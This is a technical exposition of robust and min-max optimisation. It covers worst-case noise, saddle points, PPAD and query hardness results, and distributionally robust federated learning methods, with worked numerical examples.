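Over a ball, the worst noise for a quadratic loss is easy to find. Let $g$ be the gradient at $w$ and $A$ the matrix of second derivatives, so that noise changes the loss by $g^\top\Delta+\frac12\Delta^\top A\Delta$. For a convex loss and a ball of radius $r$, the worst noise satisfies

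$$(\mu I-A)\Delta=g,\qquad \|\Delta\|=r,$$

for some $\mu$ no smaller than the largest eigenvalue of $A$, which is the greatest curvature in any direction. To see that these conditions are enough, subtract $\frac{\mu}{2}(\|\Delta\|^2-r^2)$ from the change in loss. The resulting function is concave, so its stationary point is its global maximum. It is at least as large as the change in loss everywhere in the ball and equal to it on the surface, so the same $\Delta$ is the worst noise. The solution gets shorter as $\mu$ grows, which leaves a search over one number. (If $g$ has no component along the direction of greatest curvature, $\mu$ may have to equal the largest eigenvalue, and a multiple of that direction makes up the missing length.)

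In the example with three vertices, a ball of radius $\sqrt3$ contains the box, and the worst loss in the ball is 2.25. Solving the easy problem over the ball thus gives an upper bound on the hard problem over the box, whose answer is 2.

The inner maximisation over a ball can still be NP-hard for convex losses of degree four. Let $k$ be the size of the largest group of vertices in a graph that are all joined to one another. A theorem that Theodore Motzkin and Ernst Straus published in 1965 implies that the maximum of $\sum\Delta_i^2\Delta_j^2$ on the unit sphere, summed over ordered pairs of joined vertices, is $1-1/k$. Finding $k$ is NP-hard, so finding this maximum is too. Adding $C\|\Delta\|^4$ with a large enough $C$ makes the function convex, and the problem stays as hard because the added term is constant on the sphere.

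Ang and colleagues assert without proof that finding the global minimum is NP-hard in general because the worst noise is unavailable. The worst noise is hard to find for general losses, but it can be found for quadratic losses and the ball they use.

If $F$ is convex, the outer problem is convex too, because $F(w+\Delta)$ is convex in $w$ for every $\Delta$ and the maximum of convex functions is convex. If we knew the worst noise $\Delta^*$ for any $w$, $\nabla F(w+\Delta^*)$ would be a subgradient of $\phi$, and subgradient steps with shrinking step sizes would lead to the global minimum. For convex $F$, all the difficulty therefore lies in the inner problem of finding $\Delta^*$. For a neural network, the outer problem is also non-convex, and minimising non-convex functions globally is NP-hard in general, even without noise.

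### Convex sets do not guarantee a saddle point

A saddle point of $F(w+\Delta)$ is a pair $(w^*,\Delta^*)$ for which

$$F(w^*+\Delta)\le F(w^*+\Delta^*)\le F(w+\Delta^*)$$

for every model $w$ and every noise $\Delta$ in the uncertainty set. Neither a different noise against the same model nor a different model against the same noise gives that side a better result.

Ang and colleagues observe that the models and the noises both form convex sets and write that "there always exists a saddle point". The classical minimax theorem also requires the objective to be convex in $w$ and concave in $\Delta$. Since $F(w+\Delta)$ depends on $w$ and $\Delta$ in the same way, it meets this condition only if $F$ is both convex and concave, which makes $F$ linear up to a constant.

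A saddle point could still exist when the theorem does not apply, but a short proof shows that this is rare. Let $w$ be any vector, let the noise have length at most $r$, and let $m$ be the minimum of $F$.

For any fixed $\Delta$, shifting $w$ by $-\Delta$ cancels the noise, so $\min_wF(w+\Delta)=m$. Swapping the order of min and max then gives $\max_\Delta\min_wF(w+\Delta)=m$, the minimum without noise. At a saddle point, the second inequality gives $F(w^*+\Delta^*)=m$. The first inequality then gives $F(w^*+\Delta)\le m$ for every $\Delta$ in the ball. Since $F$ is never below $m$, $F(w^*+\Delta)=m$ for every such $\Delta$. Conversely, if $F$ equals $m$ on a ball of radius $r$, then the centre of the ball and any $\Delta$ in the noise set form a saddle point.

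A saddle point exists only if some model has the lowest possible loss under every noise in the set. With the hinge loss $\max(0,1-v)$, $w^*=1+r$ is such a model, because the loss is zero for all $v\ge1$. The loss $F(v)=v^2/2$ has no flat region, and its min-max problem has no saddle point. Its best model is $w=0$, with a worst-case loss of $r^2/2$, while swapping the min and max gives a value of 0. Alternating best responses never converge. The best model against noise $r$ is $-r$, the worst noise against that model is $-r$, the best model against that noise is $r$, and so on.

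A saddle point may not exist even when the model is kept in a bounded set. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) gives the example $(x-y)^2$ for $x$ and $y$ between 0 and 1. The minimising side can guarantee 1/4 by choosing $x=1/2$, but it could get 0 if it knew $y$. The paper also proves that deciding whether even an approximate saddle point exists is NP-hard.

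Requiring the inequalities only for small moves does not help either. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, show that $\sin(x+y)$ has no saddle point, local or global. If no small change of $x$ lowers the sine, it is at a trough, so any small change of $y$ raises it and $y$ cannot be a local maximum. This function has the form $F(w+\Delta)$, and the same argument works for any $F$ that has no region where it is constant.

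Robust training can still have a solution. The model is chosen before the noise, so a solution is a $w$ that minimises $\phi(w)$, paired with the worst noise for that $w$. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan call such a pair a global minimax point. One always exists for a continuous function on closed and bounded sets, although finding one is NP-hard in general. For $F(v)=v^2/2$, the global minimax points are $w=0$ with noise $r$ or $-r$.

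The order of the choices also matters locally. In their example $-x^2+5xy-y^2$, the point $(0,0)$ is not a local saddle point, because moving $x$ away from 0 lowers the value if $y$ stays at 0. But if $y$ responds with its best choice, $5x/2$, the value becomes $21x^2/4$, so $x=0$ is the best choice.

### Why descent works for minimisation and fails for min-max

In ordinary non-convex minimisation, one can settle for a stationary point, which takes little computation to find. Suppose the gradient of $g$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. A gradient step of size $1/L$ then lowers $g$ by at least $\|\nabla g\|^2/(2L)$, so $T$ steps lower it by at least $T\varepsilon^2/(2L)$ if the gradient stays longer than $\varepsilon$. If $g$ can fall by at most $B$ in total, gradient descent reaches a gradient of length $\varepsilon$ or less within about $2LB/\varepsilon^2$ steps. With $L=B=1$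 and $\varepsilon=0.01$, that is 20,000 steps, however many parameters there are.

For a min-max problem in which $x\in X$ minimises $f$ and $y\in Y$ maximises it, a pair $(x,y)$ is an $\varepsilon$-approximate stationary point if

$$-\nabla_xf(x,y)^\top(x'-x)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad\nabla_yf(x,y)^\top(y'-y)\le\varepsilon$$

for all $x'\in X$ and $y'\in Y$. To first order, no feasible move of $x$ lowers $f$ by more than $\varepsilon$, and no feasible move of $y$ raises it by more than $\varepsilon$. This is a weak requirement. Local saddle points satisfy it, and so do the local minimax points of Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan. A proof that even such points are hard to find is therefore a strong result.

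The obvious algorithm is gradient descent-ascent, which moves $x$ down its gradient and $y$ up its gradient. The function $f=xy$ has a saddle point at $(0,0)$, and one step of size $\eta$ gives

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+\eta x_t.$$

Squaring and adding the two updates gives $x_{t+1}^2+y_{t+1}^2=(1+\eta^2)(x_t^2+y_t^2)$, so every step takes the pair further from the solution. With $\eta=0.1$, the pair turns about the origin by 5.7 degrees per step and its distance grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1.01}$, reaching 1.64 times the starting distance after 100 steps and about 145 times after 1,000. A smaller step size slows the spiral but doesn't reverse it. With $\eta=0.01$, the distance still grows by about 3% in each full turn.

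In minimisation, every step lowers the same function, so the iterates can't return to an earlier point. In descent-ascent, the steps in $x$ lower $f$ and the steps in $y$ raise it, so $f$ does not measure progress and the iterates can cycle.

Cycling alone does not mean that a problem is hard, because proving hardness requires ruling out every algorithm. The function $xy$ is linear in each variable, so the classical theory covers it, and a small change to the algorithm makes it converge. The extragradient method takes a trial step, computes the gradients there, and uses them to move from the original point. On $xy$ this multiplies the squared distance to the solution by $1-\eta^2+\eta^4$ per step, so with $\eta=0.1$ the distance shrinks to 61% of its initial value after 100 steps.

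### Problems that always have a solution

If $X$ and $Y$ are convex, closed and bounded, and $f$ is smooth, a stationary point always exists. Taking one descent-ascent step and then moving $x$ and $y$ back to the nearest points of $X$ and $Y$ defines a continuous map from $X \times Y$ to itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, this map leaves at least one point in place, and any such point is stationary. NP-hardness is a poor measure of how hard it is to find a stationary point, because it is built on questions such as "is there a solution?", and here the answer is always yes. Complexity theorists use the class PPAD instead.

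PPAD is easiest to understand through a problem called End-of-the-Line. The problem has a huge number of points, some linked by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out. Two short programs compute the next and previous points along any line. One point has an arrow out but none in, so it starts a line. That line must end, and the task is to find its end or either end of another line. Following the line works, but there can be $2^{100}$ points if each has a 100-bit label, and at a billion steps per second the walk could take about $4\times10^{13}$ years.

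PPAD contains every search problem that translates efficiently into End-of-the-Line. A problem is PPAD-hard if End-of-the-Line translates efficiently into it, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for PPAD-complete problems or proved that none exists, so PPAD-hardness is strong evidence, but not proof, that a problem can't be solved in polynomial time.

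### From tied constraints to separate ones

Daskalakis and colleagues obtained the first hardness result for local min-max solutions. The problem is to find a pair from which neither side can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by moving at most $\delta$. If $\delta$ is tiny, every pair qualifies, because $f$ hardly changes. If $\delta$ is as large as the whole feasible set, such a pair is an approximate saddle point, which may not exist. For $\delta$ below $\sqrt{2\varepsilon/L}$, a suitable pair always exists, but finding one is PPAD-complete once $\delta$ reaches about $\sqrt{\varepsilon/L}$.

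Their proof needs constraints that tie $x$ and $y$ together, so that the choices open to one side depend on what the other side has chosen. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints*, make the role of these constraints plain with a simpler proof. They take a hard problem about a vector field $V$, which assigns an arrow $V(x)$ to every point $x$. The problem, a variational inequality, is to find an $x$ with $V(x)^\top(x'-x)\ge0$ for all feasible $x'$, and it is PPAD-hard even for linear $V$. They set $f(x,y)=(x-y)^\top V(x)$ and require $x$ and $y$ to stay close together. Then

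$$\nabla_xf=V(x)+J(x)^\top(x-y),\qquad-\nabla_yf=V(x),$$

where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $V$. While $x$ and $y$ are close, the term with $J$ is small, so descent in $x$ and ascent in $y$ both move against $V$, and an approximate stationary point solves the variational inequality approximately.

This $f$ is quadratic in $x$ and linear in $y$, so the problem is nonconvex-concave (nonconvex in $x$, concave in $y$). Such problems take only polynomially many queries when the constraints on $x$ and $y$ are separate, so the hardness came from the constraints, not the objective. In robust learning the constraints are usually separate, since neither Ang and colleagues' noise ball nor Reisizadeh and colleagues' limit on affine shifts depends on the model.

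Bernasconi and Castiglioni settled the case where $x$ and $y$ are constrained independently in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (February 2026). They proved that finding approximate stationary points is PPAD-hard even when every coordinate of $x$ and $y$ ranges freely between 0 and 1.

The older proofs tie $y$ to $x$ because they need $y$ to imitate $x$, so this tie could not simply be dropped. In a game with two unrelated objectives, the second player can be rewarded for copying the first, but in a min-max problem, any reward to one player for closeness is an equal penalty to the other, who therefore moves away.

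The new proof lets $x$ and $y$ separate and stores information in the distance between them. It starts from Pure-Circuit, the PPAD-hard problem of giving every node in a circuit of logic gates, which may contain loops, the value 0, 1 or "garbage" so that all gates are satisfied. Each node $q$ has its own variables $x^q$ and $y^q$, which represent 1 if they are far apart and 0 if they are close. Each gate adds to $f$ the product of a signal $s_q$, computed from the gate's inputs, and a linking function $H_q$ of the output node's variables. The signal is meant to push those variables apart when the gate's output should be 1.

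One remaining problem is that a node's variables also affect the gates that the node feeds, which adds an unwanted term to the gradient. Bernasconi and Castiglioni therefore make $n$ copies of each pair and add $M_i(x_i^q-y_i^q)^2$ to the objective for copy $i$, with the $M_i$ spread evenly over a wide range. The unwanted term grows only like $\log n$, so if the range grows faster than that, some $M_i$ nearly cancels it.

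The other problem is that every linking function of the kind needed has stationary points with $x^q=y^q$, even when the signal is 1. A fixed-point argument shows that these false solutions are unavoidable. Bernasconi and Castiglioni's new idea is to make them hard to find by building $H_q$ from the linear variational inequality of the 2024 paper, so that any false solution solves that inequality. Every stationary point of $f$ therefore solves either the circuit or the inequality, and both problems are PPAD-hard.

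### Queries, quadratics and two variables

PPAD-hardness assumes that the algorithm can inspect a full description of $f$, and it rules out fast algorithms only if some problems in PPAD have no fast algorithm. A query bound needs no such assumption, because it counts how many times an algorithm must request the value or gradient of $f$ at a point and allows unlimited computation between requests. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, May 2026) proved that finding an $\varepsilon$-approximate stationary point on the same box can take a number of queries exponential in the dimension $d$, even when $1/\varepsilon$ grows only polynomially with $d$.

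The February proof did not imply this, because an algorithm for Pure-Circuit is given the entire circuit and has nothing to query. The May proof adds a gate that computes a hidden function, which the algorithm can learn about only by querying its values. Together with the bound of order $1/\varepsilon^2$ for minimisation, this gives an unconditional exponential gap between minimisation and min-max problems with separate constraints. Daskalakis and colleagues had already proved such a gap for tied constraints.

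The bound is exponential only in a weak sense, since it has the form $2^{\Omega(d^c)}$ for some constant $c>0$. If $c$ were 1/3 and the hidden constant were 1, the bound for a thousand dimensions would be only $2^{10}$, or about a thousand, queries. The theorem describes how the required number of queries grows for large $d$ and doesn't give the number for any particular problem.

Min-max problems can be hard even for simpler functions than the ones in these proofs, which encode whole circuits. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, June 2026) shows that the problem is already PPAD-hard for quadratic polynomials, even if no variable is squared and each variable appears in at most three terms. Linear objectives are easy, so the result can't be extended to a lower degree. The non-convexity comes from products of two minimising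 variables, such as $x_1x_2$, or of two maximising ones.

The two results rule out different things. The gradient of a quadratic in $2d$ variables is linear up to a constant, so $2d+1$ well-chosen gradient queries determine it, and no exponential lower bound on queries can hold for quadratics. Even after an algorithm has learned the whole gradient, there is no known fast way to find a stationary point.

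Both results require a high dimension. In October 2026, Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues proved CLS-hardness for the smallest case, in which each side controls a single number, in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*. CLS contains the problems in PPAD that also have a measure of progress, as minimisation does, so CLS-hardness is weaker evidence of intractability than PPAD-hardness.

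They also proved that any deterministic algorithm needs on the order of $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$ queries in the worst case. This bound grows tenfold for a hundredfold gain in accuracy, which rules out methods whose query count grows only with the number of correct digits. The bound does not make the problem impractical, because checking a fine grid on the square takes roughly $1/\varepsilon^2$ queries.

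### What the hardness theorems do not show

These worst-case theorems show that no fast method works for every smooth function (for the PPAD and CLS results, under the usual assumptions), but they don't show that training any particular neural network is hard. Bernasconi and Castiglioni offer hardness as a more fundamental explanation than non-convexity for practitioners' trouble with adversarial training. Hardness may be part of the explanation, but descent-ascent also fails on $xy$, which is an easy problem, so unstable training alone is not evidence that a problem is hard.

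Some classes of functions that are neither convex in $x$ nor concave in $y$ are tractable. *Efficient Methods for Structured Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization* (Diakonikolas, Daskalakis and Jordan, 2020) proves that, for problems without constraints, a version of the extragradient method needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps if the descent-ascent directions never point too far away from one particular solution. Diakonikolas, Daskalakis and Jordan expected general problems without constraints to be as hard as constrained ones but did not prove it, and the 2026 hardness proofs all use bounded boxes.

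Dong, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Obtaining Game-Stationary Points for Smooth Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems via First-Order Methods*, need no such reference solution. They add to $f$ a penalty that is zero exactly where the gradient in $y$ is zero, then minimise the result jointly over $x$ and $y$, so that each descent step works on a single function. This takes $1/\varepsilon^2$ gradient evaluations, up to logarithmic factors. The method works, for example, if the region that the search can reach is bounded and $f$ has no direction of zero curvature in $y$ wherever its gradient in $y$ vanishes. The curvature condition would need to be checked for a given network's loss.

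A stationary point may also be far from the worst case. In one of Dong and colleagues' examples, an adversary can shift a regression label by up to 5. The model $x=0$ with a shift of 0 is a stationary point with a loss of 0, but the worst shift gives the same model a loss of 12.5.

When the noise is added to the model, an approximate stationary point can be easy to find but useless for robustness. The gradients of $F(w+\Delta)$ with respect to $w$ and $\Delta$ are both $\nabla F(w+\Delta)$. If $w$ is unconstrained, setting $\Delta=0$ and running ordinary gradient descent on $F$ therefore gives an approximate stationary point of the min-max problem after about $1/\varepsilon^2$ queries, so the exponential query bound does not apply to this form. But the resulting $w$ is just a model trained without regard to noise, and if it is a local minimum of $F$, $\Delta=0$ is the least harmful small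 noise.

The difficulty with $F(w+\Delta)$ therefore comes from the inner maximisation, not from the search for stationary points. The proofs from max-cut and cliques show that this maximisation is NP-hard for some specially constructed losses. They do not show whether the worst small noise is hard to find for the loss of a trained network.

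## When is the worst case tractable after all?

Finding the worst case is easy when the objective is concave in the uncertain quantity. Every local maximum of a concave function is also global, so for a fixed model, gradient ascent leads to the true worst case. The loss may still be non-convex in the model, so the realistic goal remains a stationary point. But the exponential lower bounds no longer apply when the model and the uncertain quantity are constrained separately.

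The inner problem is concave in the client weights because the objective is linear in them. For shifted data, subtracting a penalty on the size of the shift can make the inner problem concave, but training then protects against smaller shifts.

### Stationary points of a loss with kinks

The worst-case loss is $\Phi(w)=\max_{u\in U}f(w,u)$. Concavity of $f$ in $u$ rules out cases like Dong and colleagues' regression example, where a stationary label shift was far from the worst one.

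If only one $u^*$ attains the maximum, then by Danskin's theorem the gradient of $\Phi$ is $\nabla_wf(w,u^*)$, the gradient with the worst case $u^*$ held fixed. When several attain it, $\Phi$ can have a kink. In the two-client example, with losses $w^2/2$ and $3(w-1)^2/2$, the worst client changes at $w\approx0.634$. The slope of $\Phi$ is about $-1.10$ just to the left and $0.63$ just to the right. The minimum is at this kink, so an algorithm that stops only when the gradient is small could get arbitrarily close to the minimum without ever stopping.

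The usual remedy is to measure progress on a smoothed version of $\Phi$, the Moreau envelope

$$\Phi_{1/2L}(w)=\min_z\left[\Phi(z)+L\|z-w\|^2\right],$$

where $L$ limits how fast the gradients of $f$ change. The envelope is the best worst-case loss available near $w$, after a charge for the distance. The charge is large enough to outweigh any downward curvature of $\Phi$, so the bracket has a single minimiser $z^*$, and the envelope's gradient is $2L(w-z^*)$. If that gradient has length $\varepsilon$, then $w$ is within $\varepsilon/(2L)$ of $z^*$, and $\Phi$ has a subgradient of length $\varepsilon$ at $z^*$. In the example, take $L=3$ and $w=0.64$. The slope of $\Phi$ is 0.64, but $z^*$ is the kink at 0.634, so the envelope's gradient is only about 0.036, and it goes to zero as $w$ approaches the kink.

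Tianyi Lin, Chi Jin and Michael Jordan analysed gradient descent-ascent by this measure in 2020, using much larger steps for $u$ than for $w$. In the nonconvex-concave case, the method needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^6$ gradient evaluations with exact gradients and $1/\varepsilon^8$ with noisy ones. If the inner problem is strongly concave, meaning its curvature is at least some fixed positive amount, $\Phi$ is smooth and the counts fall to $1/\varepsilon^2$ and $1/\varepsilon^4$. With noisy gradients and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this reduces the count from $10^8$ to $10^4$, ignoring constants.

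Yashwanth and colleagues extended the slower of the two noisy rates to federated learning, where each client has its own worst case. Their method needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^8$ gradient computations but only $1/\varepsilon^4$ communication rounds, because clients take many steps between uploads. All these results are upper bounds, and none establishes how good the stationary point is.

### Ascent on the client weights

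Mohri and colleagues' agnostic objective is $f(w,\lambda)=\sum_k\lambda_kF_k(w)$. Its derivative with respect to $\lambda_k$ is client $k$'s loss $F_k(w)$, so a client can supply its part of the ascent direction by sending one number. Their algorithm alternates between moving $w$ against $\sum_k\lambda_k\nabla F_k(w)$ and updating the weights. To update the weights, it increases each $\lambda_k$ by an amount proportional to $F_k(w)$, then projects the weights onto the nearest point in the allowed set $\Lambda$.

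In the two-client example, both weights start at 0.5 and $w$ starts at 0.75, where the losses are 0.281 and 0.094. A step of size 0.5 adds 0.141 to the first weight and 0.047 to the second. The projection then subtracts 0.094 from both so that they sum to 1 again, which leaves 0.547 and 0.453. The solution has weights of 0.634 and 0.366, which make the clients' weighted slopes cancel at the point where their losses are equal.

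Gradual ascent retains information from earlier rounds in the weights, so the server can use losses from a few clients at a time and average out the noise. The server could instead give all the weight to the client with the largest loss, which solves the inner problem exactly if $\Lambda$ allows every weighting. But it would then need every client's loss in every round, and it would often pick the wrong client when losses are estimated from small batches.

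The server must also choose which client's gradient to request. It can draw one of the $K$ clients uniformly and multiply the gradient by $K\lambda_k$ to get the right average, or draw client $k$ with probability $\lambda_k$ and use the gradient unchanged. If one of 100 clients has a weight of 0.9, uniform sampling picks that client in one round out of 100 on average and multiplies its gradient by 90, while sampling by weight picks it in nine rounds out of ten. Mohri and colleagues considered both schemes, with one client per round, and proved that for convex losses the error falls like $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds.

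### Several local steps per round

One gradient per round wastes communication. Deng, Kamani and Mahdavi (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging*, let clients take $\tau$ local steps between uploads, as in federated averaging. The weights can change only when clients and server communicate, so the server has to make up for the $\tau$ weight updates it missed. One round of their algorithm, DRFA, works like this:

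1. The server draws clients according to the current weights $\lambda$. It also draws a random step number $t'$ between 1 and $\tau$ and sends it to these clients with the current model.
2. Each selected client takes $\tau$ steps of SGD on its own data. It returns its final model and the model it had at step $t'$.
3. The server averages the final models to get the next global model, and averages the models from step $t'$ to get a snapshot.
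4. The server draws a second group of $m$ clients, this time uniformly, and sends them the snapshot. Each returns the snapshot's loss on a small batch of its data.
5. The server scales these losses by $K/m$ to account for the clients it did not ask, takes one ascent step on $\lambda$ that is $\tau$ times the normal size, and projects the result.

Choosing the step at random prevents a bias. Suppose a client's loss on the averaged model would be 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 over four local steps. Updating the weights after every step would use the sum of these losses, 2.8. Four times the final loss is only 1.6, so using only the final model would systematically underestimate the client's loss. Four times the loss at a random step is 4.0, 3.2, 2.4 or 1.6, which averages 2.8, though the random choice adds variance.

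Drawing the second group uniformly also matters, because if the server drew it by weight, a client whose weight had fallen to zero could never report that its loss had risen again.

Each selected client uploads two models per round instead of one. With ten local steps, a step-by-step method would need ten gradients, so this is still only a fifth as much to upload. The losses add just one number per client. Downlink traffic also grows because the server sends out a second model.

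Liu and colleagues use the same snapshots when each client's loss is a maximum over a Wasserstein ball of distributions. The estimate is unbiased only if the clients compute this maximum exactly. A client that stops before finding the worst distribution reports too small a loss, so the server gives it too little weight.

### Choosing clients by weight and by connection

Sampling by weight ignores how long a client takes to transmit. Xu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Client Sampling for Communication-Efficient Distributed Minimax Optimization*, take this into account with an algorithm called CE-MINIMAX. The server includes client $k$ in a round with probability $q_k$, independently of the others, and divides its weighted gradient by $q_k$ so that the average stays right. It chooses the probabilities by solving

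$$\min_q\ \sum_k\frac{\lambda_k}{q_k}+c\sum_kq_kT_k\qquad\text{with}\quad\sum_kq_k=m,\quad 0<q_k\le1,$$

where $T_k$ is the client's upload time, $c$ is a price per unit of time and $m$ is the expected number of clients. The first sum comes from a bound on the error caused by sampling. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$q_k=\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_k}{cT_k+\nu}},$$

capped at 1, with $\nu$ chosen so that the probabilities sum to $m$.

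Suppose five of ten equally weighted clients need 10 milliseconds to upload and the other five need 1, with $m=5$ and $c=0.1$ per millisecond. The rule selects each slow client with probability 0.30 and each fast one with probability 0.70. This reduces the expected upload time per round from 27.5 milliseconds under uniform sampling to about 18.5.

Even with $c=0$ the rule differs from sampling by weight, because it uses the square root of $\lambda_k$. This comes from a loose step in the bound. The exact variance from client sampling contains $\lambda_k^2/q_k$ where the bound has $\lambda_k/q_k$, and minimising the exact variance for gradients of equal length would again give probabilities proportional to $\lambda_k$. The square root may still help in practice by sampling low-weight clients more often, but the theory does not show that it is better.

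Xu and colleagues tested the method with ten clients, each holding all the images of one class, so the worst client's accuracy is also the worst class's accuracy. They used two datasets: Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, and the handwritten digits of EMNIST. Five clients took 10 milliseconds per upload and the other five took 1 millisecond. The table gives the total upload time logistic regression needed to reach a given accuracy on the worst client.

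| Method | Fashion-MNIST, 55% | EMNIST, 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case loss, CE-MINIMAX | 443 s | 149 s |
| Worst-case loss, uniform sampling | 666 s | 309 s |
| Worst-case loss, sampling by weight | 996 s | 276 s |
| Worst-case loss, all clients | 873 s | 492 s |
| Average loss, uniform sampling | not within 1,000 s | 677 s |

The saving over the best alternative is a third on the first data set and nearly a half on the second. Neither uniform sampling nor sampling by weight is consistently better than the other. The comparison favours CE-MINIMAX somewhat, because Xu and colleagues used the worst client's test accuracy to pick the best value of $c$ for each case, and the other methods have no such setting. The times are simulated and leave out the downlink.

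A small neural network gave similar results, but the theory for non-convex losses has gaps. Xu and colleagues state that with full participation, the squared gradient of the Moreau envelope decreases as $1/\sqrt T$, which would be far faster than Lin, Jin and Jordan's rate. But their bound contains a term proportional to the noise of a single client's gradient, which does not shrink with $T$. Their proof also sums inequalities that each compare the current weights with the worst weights for the current model. Most terms cancel only if the worst weights stay the same from round to round, but in the two-client example they switch from one client to the other whenever $w$ crosses 0.634. The proof for convex losses avoids this problem because it compares against fixed weights.

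### Weights without memory

Luo and colleagues do without ascent on the weights. In every round, their softmax-weighted method computes new weights directly from the current losses:

$$\lambda_k=\frac{e^{\alpha F_k(w)}}{\sum_je^{\alpha F_j(w)}}.$$

With $\alpha=0$ all clients count equally, and as $\alpha$ grows the weight moves to the client with the highest loss. If two clients have losses of 0.281 and 0.094, the first gets a weight of 0.55 at $\alpha=1$, 0.87 at $\alpha=10$ and practically 1 at $\alpha=100$.

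The softmax-weighted loss of $n$ clients is at most $\ln n/\alpha$ below the largest loss. To see this, take logarithms in the formula, multiply by $\lambda_k$ and sum, which gives

$$\sum_k\lambda_kF_k=\frac1\alpha\Big(\ln\sum_je^{\alpha F_j}-H(\lambda)\Big),$$

where $H(\lambda)=-\sum_k\lambda_k\ln\lambda_k$ is the entropy of the weights. The logarithm of the sum is at least $\alpha\max_jF_j$, and the entropy is at most $\ln n$. The convergence theorem asks for $\alpha\ge2\ln n/\varepsilon'$, where $\varepsilon'$ is the part of the error that comes from optimisation. For 100 clients and $\varepsilon'=0.1$, that means $\alpha\ge92$.

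The method was built for problems with a second requirement, such as a limit on how differently the model treats two groups of people. In each round, clients reduce the softmax-weighted violation of the limit if it exceeds a threshold, and otherwise they reduce the loss. Each client sends only a few scalars besides its model update. For convex losses and full participation, reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, and each client uses about $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples per round to estimate the losses.

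Luo and colleagues compared their method with a penalty method and one that runs ascent on separate constraint variables, using breast-cancer data and census incomes. On the cancer data, their method reached a lower worst-client loss with similar constraint violation, both with all clients and with half of them in each round. The income experiment used a neural network, which the convex theory does not cover, and $\alpha=1$. The theorem would require $\alpha\ge14$ for $\varepsilon'=0.1$ even with two clients. The results therefore show that the method is easy to tune, but at $\alpha=1$ it minimizes something between the average loss and the worst client's loss.

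The softmax weights keep no memory between rounds, which is a drawback under partial participation. In each round, the server computes the softmax only over the $m$ clients it has drawn uniformly. If one client out of 100 does much worse than the rest and the server draws ten at a time, that client influences only one round in ten on average. Under ascent on $\lambda$, it would keep its high weight between the rounds in which it is drawn.

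The theorem for partial participation assumes that this situation does not arise. It requires that for every $t$ up to some $\sigma$, at least a fraction $t/\sigma$ of the clients have losses within $t$ of the worst. The sampling error is then of order $\sigma/m$ when the server draws a small share of the clients. Suppose 99 clients have equal losses and one client's loss is higher by 1. Only 1% of the clients then have losses less than 1 below the worst, so $\sigma$ must be at least 100. With $m=10$, the error term is about 10, which is ten times the gap that the method is supposed to close. The guarantee is useful when many clients do nearly as badly as the worst one, but it gives little information about a lone client that the model fails.

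### A penalty that makes the inner problem concave

Client weights were concave from the start, but a loss is rarely concave in the data. Aman Sinha, Hongseok Namkoong and John Duchi showed in 2017 how to get concavity by replacing the hard limit on the shift with a penalty. For a data point $x_0$ they maximise, in the simplest case,

$$\ell(w;x)-\gamma\|x-x_0\|^2$$

over $x$. Let $L$ now be the loss's smoothness in the data, a cap on how fast its gradient with respect to $x$ changes. The second derivative of $\ell$ in any direction is then at most $L$, and the penalty subtracts exactly $2\gamma$. The difference has a second derivative of at most $L-2\gamma$ everywhere, which is negative once $\gamma>L/2$. Choosing $\gamma$ above $L$ is therefore more than enough. (If the penalty has a factor of 1/2, the threshold is $L$ itself.)

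The inner problem is then strongly concave, so each data point has exactly one worst shift, and gradient ascent finds it quickly. With $\gamma=L$, the downward curvature lies between $L$ and $3L$, and a gradient step of size $1/(2L)$ at least halves the distance to that shift, so ten steps reduce it by a factor of at least a thousand.

Maximising the penalised loss separately at each data point gives the same worst case as searching over whole distributions. Transport cost and expected loss both add up over the mass being moved, so the worst distribution under the penalty sends each data point to its own worst position. This also gives a certificate, since any distribution whose transport cost from the data is at most $\varepsilon$ has an expected loss of at most $\gamma\varepsilon$ plus the average of the penalised maxima. With the true inner maximum available, this bound can be computed.

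In exchange, the designer loses control over the size of the uncertainty set. Strong concavity implies that the worst shift satisfies

$$\|x^*-x_0\|\le\frac{\|\nabla_x\ell(w;x_0)\|}{2\gamma-L}.$$

For $\gamma\ge L$, the shift $\delta$ can't be longer than the gradient's length divided by $L$. The two-client example shows this effect. Its two losses have curvatures 1 and 3, and $\delta$ moves the model from $w$ to $w+\delta$.

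| $\gamma$ | Worst shift for client 1 at $w=0.75$ | Worst shift for client 2 at $w=0.75$ | Best $w$ for the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | unbounded | none |
| 2 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0.900 |
| 3 | 0.15 | −0.25 | 0.833 |
| 10 | 0.04 | −0.04 | 0.770 |

At $\gamma=1$ the penalty is too weak for client 2, whose penalised loss grows without limit as the shift grows. At $\gamma=10$ the problem is very easy to solve, but the model is almost at 0.75, the solution without any protection.

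The certificate is tightest at the radius that the penalty induces. At $w=0.75$ and $\gamma=2$, the penalised maximum is 0.375 for both clients, so for shifts of up to 0.25, the bound on each client's loss is $0.375+2\times0.25^2=0.5$. This equals client 1's worst loss, but client 2's worst loss is only 0.375. The bound is loose for client 2 because the penalty induces a shift three times as long for that client.

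In a ReLU network, whose units output $\max(0,v)$, the gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on, so $L$ is infinite and no $\gamma$ guarantees concavity.

### The same penalty does little against noise on the model

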